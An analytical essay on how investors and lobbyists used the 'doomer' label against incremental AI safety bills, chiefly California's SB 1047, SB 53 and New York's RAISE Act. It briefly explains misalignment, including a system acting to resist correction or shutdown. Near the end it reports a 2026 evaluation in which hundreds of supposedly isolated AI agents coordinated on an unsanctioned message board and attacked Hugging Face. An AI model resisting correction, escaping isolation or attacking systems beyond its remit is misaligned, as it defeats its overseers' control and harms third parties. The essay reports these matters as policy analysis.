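# How opponents of AI regulation used the "doomer" label against incremental safety bills

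## Extinction warnings and Marc Andreessen's answer in 2023

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Since 2023, some American investors and lobbyists have used the word, and the beliefs behind it, against incremental bills, which call for limited steps by AI developers, such as safety plans, incident reports or audits, without stopping development. They argue that lawmakers should reject a bill because some of its supporters hold extreme views about AI. They have also objected on grounds of cost, competition and harm to open-source software (programs that anyone may download and modify), and the merit of those objections does not depend on who supports a bill.

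The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the best-known early version of the argument from association in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He published the essay on June 6, 2023, in response to a series of public warnings over the previous three months.

### The warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. In an open letter later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

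Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a March 29 article for Time, he called for states to agree to an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not urging private individuals to attack anyone. Safety advocates later argued over whether such passages hurt their more moderate colleagues, a possibility that scholars of social movements discuss as the radical flank effect.

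On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contained no policy, but two weeks earlier Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. His testimony gave critics a concrete reason to ask who would benefit from regulation.

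### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to a wide public, and co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually known as a16z. He was also known for his essays. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, interviewer Ben Thompson called the AI essay and two earlier ones "seminal" and said he generally shared the AI essay's outlook.

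Andreessen's firm, a16z, had a good deal of money at stake, having backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, which cited The Information. Its interests also differed from those of the largest technology companies. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) wrote for a16z that most of the gains from AI had so far gone to incumbents such as Google and Meta, and that generative AI was the first kind to let startups seriously threaten them. A licensing system that only large companies could afford would have endangered that opportunity.

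Andreessen was open about the essay's political purpose. He told Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Shin (2023) covered the remark for Fortune in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

### Code that wants nothing

Andreessen spends much of the essay arguing for the benefits of AI, from tutors for every child to faster science and higher wages. He then takes up five feared harms, beginning with extinction. He answers that fear directly but briefly, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He reasons that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

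Most of the researchers who signed the spring warnings were worried about misalignment, not about software coming alive. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers train a system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, but the measure only approximates what they want, so a capable system may learn to score well in ways they did not foresee. Since nearly any objective is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, a very capable system might also act to keep people from correcting it or switching it off. It could do this without being alive, having feelings or meaning harm, just as a chess program plays to win.

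The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied a week after the essay appeared, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. His main objection was that Andreessen had questioned the motives of people who worry about AI without engaging with misalignment. Patel called it obviously false that builders fully control whatever they build, and thought a programmer as experienced as Andreessen should know that. He pointed out that the engineers behind the Chernobyl power plant did not want a meltdown.

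Patel's examples are good evidence against the claim that ownership guarantees control. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because a reactor can fail disastrously without threatening the species. A skeptic may reasonably ask how a statistical model would get from misbehavior to catastrophe. Andreessen could have pressed that question, but his toaster comparison addresses only whether AI has a will, not what a powerful system might do without one.

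Andreessen makes a stronger argument when he calls the extinction claim unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would falsify it and how anyone could tell that a danger zone was near. These were fair questions in 2023, when the people issuing warnings had not agreed on a threshold. But researchers can test parts of their case, such as whether a model deceives its operators, resists correction or helps a novice make a weapon. The demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with opposition to every new rule, because safety testing and incident reports are among the ways a government would get that evidence. Andreessen's own assurance that AI "will not destroy the world" is also a forecast, and he doesn't say what would falsify it.

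### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Most of Andreessen's answer concerns the people giving the warnings. He borrows a model that the economist Bruce Yandle set out in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983 to explain why some regulations pass and last. Yandle's example was the law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to act. Bootleggers support it because they profit when their legal competitors are shut for a day.

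Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists are sincere believers in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and that the public ends up with regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve established firms. As proof, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the largest banks. Those banks grew much larger afterward, but he does not show that the law caused the growth.

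Up to this point the model yields a serious warning about how rules get written. Andreessen himself says that it is not enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", and he promises to judge the arguments on their merits. When he reaches extinction he makes an exception. The believers' position is so extreme, he writes, and is "already calling for physical violence", that he will question their motives after all. He offers three explanations for what they say:

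- Scientists who build AI and also warn about it are boasting, since a confession of guilt is a way to claim importance.
- Safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers", which makes them bootleggers in disguise.
- Concern about AI risk has become a cult, of a kind for which California is famous.

Andreessen gives the most space to the cult comparison. He quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation of the world is near, and inserts AI into it in brackets. The arrival of AI becomes the coming transformation, and bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes become the dramatic events that believers think can change the world. He concludes from this that "their extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society".

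The charge of violence has a basis in Yudkowsky's article, which did contemplate military force and nuclear risk, but Andreessen exaggerates it in two ways. He lists nuclear war among the "restrictions" that believers argue for, whereas Yudkowsky had described it as a risk worth running. He also treats Yudkowsky's proposal as representative of a position whose other public documents proposed a six-month pause or nothing specific. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, made the second point in his annotations to Andreessen's essay, calling Yudkowsky hardly a typical critic. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that shouting "cult" doesn't answer the question of whether it will.

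The millenarian pattern fits too many people to be of much use. It fits Andreessen himself, who expects a transformation of his own and at one point describes the replacement of all human labor as a path to "a material utopia". A prediction of enormous change may be right or wrong, and its resemblance to older prophecies is a reason to examine the evidence closely. Andreessen's passage on the cult doesn't do that. A fellow venture capitalist made the same objection in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, complaining that Andreessen psychoanalyzes people who voice concerns when he should be addressing the issue.

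### The word "doomer"

People were using the label "doomer" before Andreessen did. In the 2000s, members of online forums about peak oil used it for people who expected industrial society to collapse as oil ran short. Around 2018, the word spread through an internet meme about a despairing young man. By early 2023, it was common in arguments about AI on social media, where some of the people it described jokingly called themselves doomers.

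Andreessen's essay widened the term "doomer" to cover not only people who fear extinction, but also people who worry about hate speech and misinformation ("this kind of doomer") and economists and commentators who expect automation to destroy jobs. These groups disagree about a great deal, including whether extinction deserves attention. Giving them a single insulting name makes them look like one movement and lets the reputation of its most extreme members affect how people see the rest. Fortune used the word in the headline of *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023), the day after the essay was published. a16z was still using it nearly three years later, writing in its summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) that "AI utopians and doomers" alike are too optimistic about the pace of change.

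### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In October 2023, Andreessen extended his argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths a prevented AI would have averted are "a form of murder". He has a point that if AI speeds up medicine, delay harms people, and regulators tend to overlook them because nobody can identify them. But the size of the harm depends on how long a given rule delays a given treatment, which Andreessen does not estimate. A requirement to publish a safety plan might cause almost no delay. He had also faulted believers in AI risk for demanding drastic measures against a harm they could not demonstrate, yet here he assigned guilt for the loss of benefits that had not yet arrived.

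Andreessen also defined the opposition broadly. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists its various names, starting with "existential risk" and later including "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but then describes the people who hold those ideas as suffering from resentment. The list matters more than this diagnosis for the later fights over legislation, because incremental bills typically require risk management, which is routine in banking, aviation and medicine. By placing it in the same campaign as existential risk, Andreessen made it possible to treat a request for a safety plan as a milder form of the demand for a halt.

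Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the manifesto's passage on saving lives would have made a powerful case by itself, but the list of enemies spoiled it.

### From the believers to the rule

A rule is not bad merely because some of its supporters hold extreme views, since others can support it for better reasons. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero may still want AI companies to report serious incidents, because of fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Andreessen himself accepts, with the words "no question", the fifth risk on his list, which is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He replies that existing law already forbids nearly everything such people would do, and that defenders can use AI too. That reply deserves an answer on its merits, and its strength does not depend on whether anyone fears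 extinction.

Andreessen's case against bans also does not apply to smaller measures. He argues that to stop the spread of AI, a government would have to monitor every computer and send "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize processors. This is a serious objection to a ban but is irrelevant to a reporting requirement for a handful of very large companies. Yet his conclusions apply to both, since he wants the big companies to build as fast as they can and no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever".

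Opponents could connect the supporters' beliefs to a modest bill by arguing that small rules grow. If the people behind a reporting requirement ultimately want a halt, they may use the new agency or legal definitions to get there. Andreessen makes a similar claim about rules on speech, calling the slippery slope "an inevitability" and citing the history of social media moderation. Supporters' ultimate aims are relevant evidence of whether a rule will grow, but they are not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on what powers the bill grants, who would hold them and whether expanding them would require another vote of the legislature.

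A speaker's financial interest is a good reason for doubt when a claim rests on the speaker's authority and the audience cannot check it. It matters little once someone has laid out an argument in full, because readers can then examine its steps. In 2023 it was reasonable to wonder why executives who signed a statement about extinction kept building the technology, though some of them answered that less careful rivals would build it anyway. The same test applies to Andreessen, whose firm stood to gain from light regulation. His rule that anyone with a salary or grant for work on AI risk is "probably a Bootlegger" would disqualify most experts on any subject, as well as investors.

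Yandle's model is most useful when readers apply it to the text of a specific proposal. A license that every developer must buy would favor incumbents, as Andreessen feared. Duties limited to the companies with the largest budgets would burden the firms he cast as bootleggers, though startups could still bear costs indirectly, depending on how the proposal is drafted. In 2024, Andreessen's partner Martin Casado used the model to argue against a California bill.

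## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against it, and many of their objections concerned its likely effects on startups and open-source software. But some opponents also made arguments about where the bill came from, which had much less to do with its text.

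### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The only other models it covered were those made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if that work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

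Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

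The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not mention extinction.

SB 1047 required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, ensure they could shut it down, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. A first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training. These duties went beyond disclosure, but the bill did not require a license or limit the size of models.

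Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. They responded jointly to its defeat in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that this nonprofit received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good using evidence and reasoning. Opponents were therefore right that people who fear extinction had helped produce the bill. Even Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, described its purpose as reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

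### Amendments and votes

Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some changes made it stricter, such as the outside audits and the removal of an exemption that an Assembly committee proposed in June. The August changes mostly weakened it. At the request of the AI company Anthropic, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm was done or imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment and said it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. Legislators also dropped the criminal penalty for lying in safety documents, replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board, and changed the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance"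 to "reasonable care", a standard with a long history in the courts.

Wiener said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom. He also said he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Brookings' assessment.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the roll call in the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. (Astral Codex Ten gave the totals as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.) Between the two Senate votes, after a summer of intense lobbying, the noes rose by eight and the ayes fell by two.

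### "Spirit rather than the letter"

Martin Casado gave his account of the bill's origins in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an August 2024 episode of the podcast Sriram Krishnan hosted with Aarthi Ramamurthy. Krishnan, like Casado, was a partner at a16z. When Krishnan asked what the bill was, Casado said he would describe its "spirit rather than the letter" because the letter kept changing. This was fair, as the Assembly amended the bill on August 19 and again on August 22. His summary of the bill's duties was roughly accurate.

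Ramamurthy then asked who was behind the bill, and Casado answered with Andreessen's model of Baptists and bootleggers. He traced the Baptists, the sincere believers, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Casado said he loved the book but considered it a thought experiment about an ideal AI, unconnected to any real system. He said rich donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn later paid to have Bostrom's fears applied to language models. He called the result a billionaire-funded "Doomer line" that began before the technology existed.

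Casado had more trouble identifying the model's bootleggers, those who stood to profit from the bill. He named no company when he reached that part of the model, and moved on to Wiener, whom he later called a rogue politician. Toward the end, he did argue that a legal standard based on best practice would suit Anthropic, which spends heavily on safety. But Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, with Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favor. Opposition from most of the largest companies is evidence against the idea that the bill was a device for protecting them. Casado also included Reid Hoffman among the movement's donors, although Astral Codex Ten counted Hoffman among the bill's influential opponents.

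Krishnan traced the bill to online arguments between effective altruists and technology optimists, calling it "a projection" of them, and mentioned the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said that a "minor extremist school of thought" could almost become law by reaching one person in power. He also put the supporters' case to Casado at some length, including the argument that even a one or two percent chance of disaster might justify precautions.

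Their colleague Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, had already told an a16z interviewer in June that legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue like Skynet, the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films. Yet in the same answer he accepted that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The bill's first two categories of critical harm, involving weapons and cyberattacks, were harms that people could cause with a model's help, and only the third bore any resemblance to Skynet.

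Brian Chau made the link most bluntly in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an article about the August amendments in the newsletter From the New World. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had written that the bill had little evidence behind it, would hurt open-source development, used arbitrary thresholds and addressed risks that were the federal government's responsibility. Chau said he would make explicit what she had only implied, that the bill served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires". None of Lofgren's objections depended on who funded the sponsors, and Wiener could have answered them with evidence or new drafting. He could not have answered Chau's charge by amending the bill, because it concerned the donors' beliefs.

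Chau acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, notably on criminal liability, but he took their timing as a sign of deceit and accused Wiener of saving them for August to change the narrative. He had some reason to complain about the publicity, since the Center for AI Safety advertised the "elimination" of a regulatory division that a board with a similar name had replaced. Still, deleting a perjury clause should satisfy an opponent who objects to that clause. If he objects instead to the authors' belief in doomsday, he has no reason to be satisfied by any deletion and may treat each concession as a maneuver.

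Krishnan gave a better reason for looking beyond the bill's text, arguing that light rules tend to grow. He pointed to Europe's privacy law, which in his view left users clicking on cookie notices and helped the large companies it was meant to restrain. He said critics might later use safety plans to portray open-source models as unsafe because their developers had written less thorough documents. This argument is about how people would use a law, and its strength doesn't depend on who proposed the law. SB 1047 did limit one kind of growth, since the agency could not lower the dollar thresholds without a new vote of the legislature. But auditors and courts would still have decided much of what reasonable care meant in practice.

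Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered the argument from association. He told KQED that people didn't have to find the Terminator scenario plausible to support the bill, because AI could also help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The bill's coalition provides some evidence for his point. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

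Supporters also judged opponents by their connections. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", according to Goldman. Astral Codex Ten speculated about Nancy Pelosi's AI investments after she opposed the bill.

### Objections that did not depend on the sponsors

The bill's effect on open source was probably its most serious problem. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, loses control over what others do with them. SB 1047 still required the original developer to take reasonable care over copies others modified, as long as the fine-tuning stayed below the bill's threshold. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that publishing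 a dangerous model was itself unreasonable.

Casado argued that Meta would stop releasing its models under such a rule, which would hurt the startups and academics who build on them. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, told KQED that even the threat of a lawsuit would discourage large companies from sharing. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for open models, sympathized with the bill's aims but told Goldman that public bodies and coalitions of researchers might also train models large enough to fall under it.

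Wiener replied on July 1 in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that developers had to maintain a shutdown capability only while a model was in their possession, and that people harmed by a model could already sue under existing law. The first point rebuts the claim that a "kill switch" would make open release impossible. The second is less reassuring, because a company may fear a state attorney general enforcing a specific statute more than a private lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. Someone who shared all the sponsors' fears about AI could still have opposed the bill for this reason.

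Opponents objected that the thresholds would cover small companies and miss some dangerous models. Midha predicted that falling costs would soon let small developers reach the computing threshold, and said nobody knew whether the $100 million included salaries, data or failed training runs. Casado said that $100 million was not much for an AI startup and that he worked with private companies planning to spend that amount. He also argued that size had nothing to do with danger, since someone could build a small, specialized model for designing weapons. The final text counted only the cost of computing, which settled part of Midha's question but left Casado's point about small models largely unanswered. Wiener defended the threshold as a way to exempt models that current evidence suggested were harmless. That was a sensible aim, but the threshold would also have exempted a cheap, dangerous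 model.

Casado's main argument was about marginal risk, the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. He said the early internet had given policymakers concrete evidence of a new problem, such as the Morris worm, a program that spread between computers and disabled them. He argued that AI had produced nothing comparable, and that even researchers who cared about safety thought it was too early for policy. He repeated the argument in Fortune that December, in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (Casado, 2024), citing fears about the language model GPT-2 and about election deepfakes that had come to little.

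This is a reasonable test, and SB 1047 partly adopted it by excluding harm from information available elsewhere. But in the Fortune article, Casado defined marginal risk as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy. By that definition, a large increase in the speed or number of familiar attacks might not count, even if it caused great damage. Casado also wanted research to establish the danger before the state wrote new rules, while the sponsors thought the first clear evidence might be a disaster.

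Two of his factual claims are now out of date. He told Krishnan that progress seemed to be slowing, as it always had in computer systems, though he acknowledged that new advances could restart it. The paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, reported a best score of 8 percent in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2 percent with tools.

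Casado also said that AI had produced no threats beyond those of existing software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ordinary software does not organize itself this way. Midha's narrower claim, that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, has held up better. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that British officials saw a marked rise in attacks using AI agents but considered them faster and cheaper rather than novel.

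Lofgren and OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle such risks because it has the expertise on weapons, and because a single national rule would spare companies from following different ones in each state. But Goldman reported that Congress had largely put off AI legislation until after the 2024 election, so in practice the choice that year was between a state rule and none. Wiener also rejected the claim that companies could avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer doing business there.

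### Claims about the text

Some objections described provisions that the bill did not contain. Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", and Midha spoke of researchers risking jail time. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and Brookings agreed. Brookings also rejected claims that developers had to guarantee the safety of every possible use, because the earlier text said that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. It found the kill switch complaint harder to judge, because until the final amendments one clause could be read as covering models outside the developer's control.

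Wiener also made a mistake in his letter, writing that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to take precautions. Brookings and KQED both describe a restriction of that kind as one of the August amendments, made more than a month after the letter.

Brookings thought misstatements about certainty probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard from the bill. This is better evidence of influence than any available for the doomer label, because it links a specific claim to a specific change in the text.

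### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even basic functions of a large system. These reasons resemble Casado's arguments about size and about regulating applications, but Newsom did not mention doomers, donors or effective altruism. He also rejected other parts of the opponents' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, said that safety protocols must be adopted, and thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

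Supporters of the bill doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that the governor thought the bill was not comprehensive enough, and noted that he had faced heavy lobbying. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor who apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The blog also named Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Its account is plausible but unproven, because it relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

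According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents released a poll with wording hostile to the bill. The two sides then agreed on neutral wording for another poll, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. This suggests that the campaign had not made the bill unpopular, but the result is not evidence of whether the label changed any minds, since most respondents had probably heard little about the bill. The final decision was in any case up to Governor Gavin Newsom.

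Newsom heard the label, the objections to the bill's text and the appeals from his donors during the same few months, often from the same people. If the label helped the bill's opponents, it may have made him more receptive to arguments about evidence or made the sponsors seem less worth pleasing, and neither effect would appear in a veto message. He might equally have vetoed the bill for the sake of California's technology industry if nobody had used the word. a16z ran the most conspicuous campaign, but Astral Codex Ten suggested that it might not have had the most political influence, and said that Conway's reasons for opposing the bill were not fully clear.

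## Leading the Future and the RAISE Act in 2025 and 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on rules for the most capable AI models. In a report published in June 2025, they favored public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener expanded a pending bill, SB 53, to follow those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a weaker version. By then some of the investors who had fought SB 1047 were funding a national campaign against state AI laws, and the campaign had chosen a sponsor of the RAISE Act as its first target.

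### Two narrower laws

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties if they break it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and refrain from punishing employees who report grave dangers.

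The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The last of these is close to what the people called doomers fear, but Newsom still signed the bill, so mentioning it was evidently no obstacle for him when the duties were light.

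Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member and former software engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill, and had dropped outside audits because the industry would not accept them. Hochul then obtained changes that removed the ban on release, cut the penalties and brought much of the text into line with SB 53.

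| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as signed, with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of size | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
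| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training cost for a first violation | $1 million per violation | $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Law | Changed before signing | Law |

Neither law, in its final form, holds a developer responsible for what others do with modified copies of its model. Opponents therefore could not simply repeat the most serious objection to SB 1047, which was that it would do so. They mostly argued that states should not write such rules at all.

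### The super PAC and its donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial backing. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network's supporters included a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity, and Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. It promised to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those who held the industry back, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

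Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. Earlier in 2025, a16z and OpenAI had supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill. The super PAC gave donors another way to pursue that goal. It was modeled on Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that had helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The new group's two leaders were Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman who had worked for Democrats in New York, and Zac Moffatt, who ran a Republican consulting firm.

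Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Wall Street Journal report that the group's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks had publicly criticized "AI doomers". But Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) cited an NBC News report that the administration was frustrated by the group's ties to Democratic operatives.

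### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his industry was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups.

In the fight over SB 1047, Casado struggled to identify a "bootlegger," someone who would profit from the regulation. Sacks later said Anthropic was one, using its warnings to win favorable rules.

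Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in a public statement. He said the company preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 was designed to crush startups, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had nothing to gain. The company already published a safety plan, so the law would require little extra work from it, and customers might come to see its approach as the official standard. The advantage would be modest, though, because its largest rivals had also published plans. Sacks's argument would have been stronger if he had identified a provision that protected Anthropic from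 competition.

### What the group told reporters

When the group launched, Vlasto and Moffatt told The Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow the deployment of AI, keep American workers from its benefits and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They announced their opposition to Bores on November 17, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's signature. In a statement quoted by Newsio, they accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country. They called laws like his uninformed and bureaucratic, and said such laws would help China win the race for AI leadership. Another spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also invoked China in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, warning about groups that "want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence".

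None of these statements, as quoted, uses the word "doomer" or mentions extinction. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) included quashing a debate over whether AI might overpower humanity among the committee's purposes, but in the newspaper's words, not the committee's. The group's allies, including Sacks and a16z, did use the label explicitly.

Vlasto and Moffatt made a vaguer version of the argument from association. Their phrase "vast force" covered both people who wanted to halt AI and legislators who wanted large companies to publish safety plans, and it attributed the same aim to both. The word "ideological" likewise drew attention to the sponsors' beliefs. Hunt's remark about China went further by attributing to opponents a wish that Bores had not expressed and the RAISE Act did not contain. Bores told NOTUS that regulation need not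 slow innovation.

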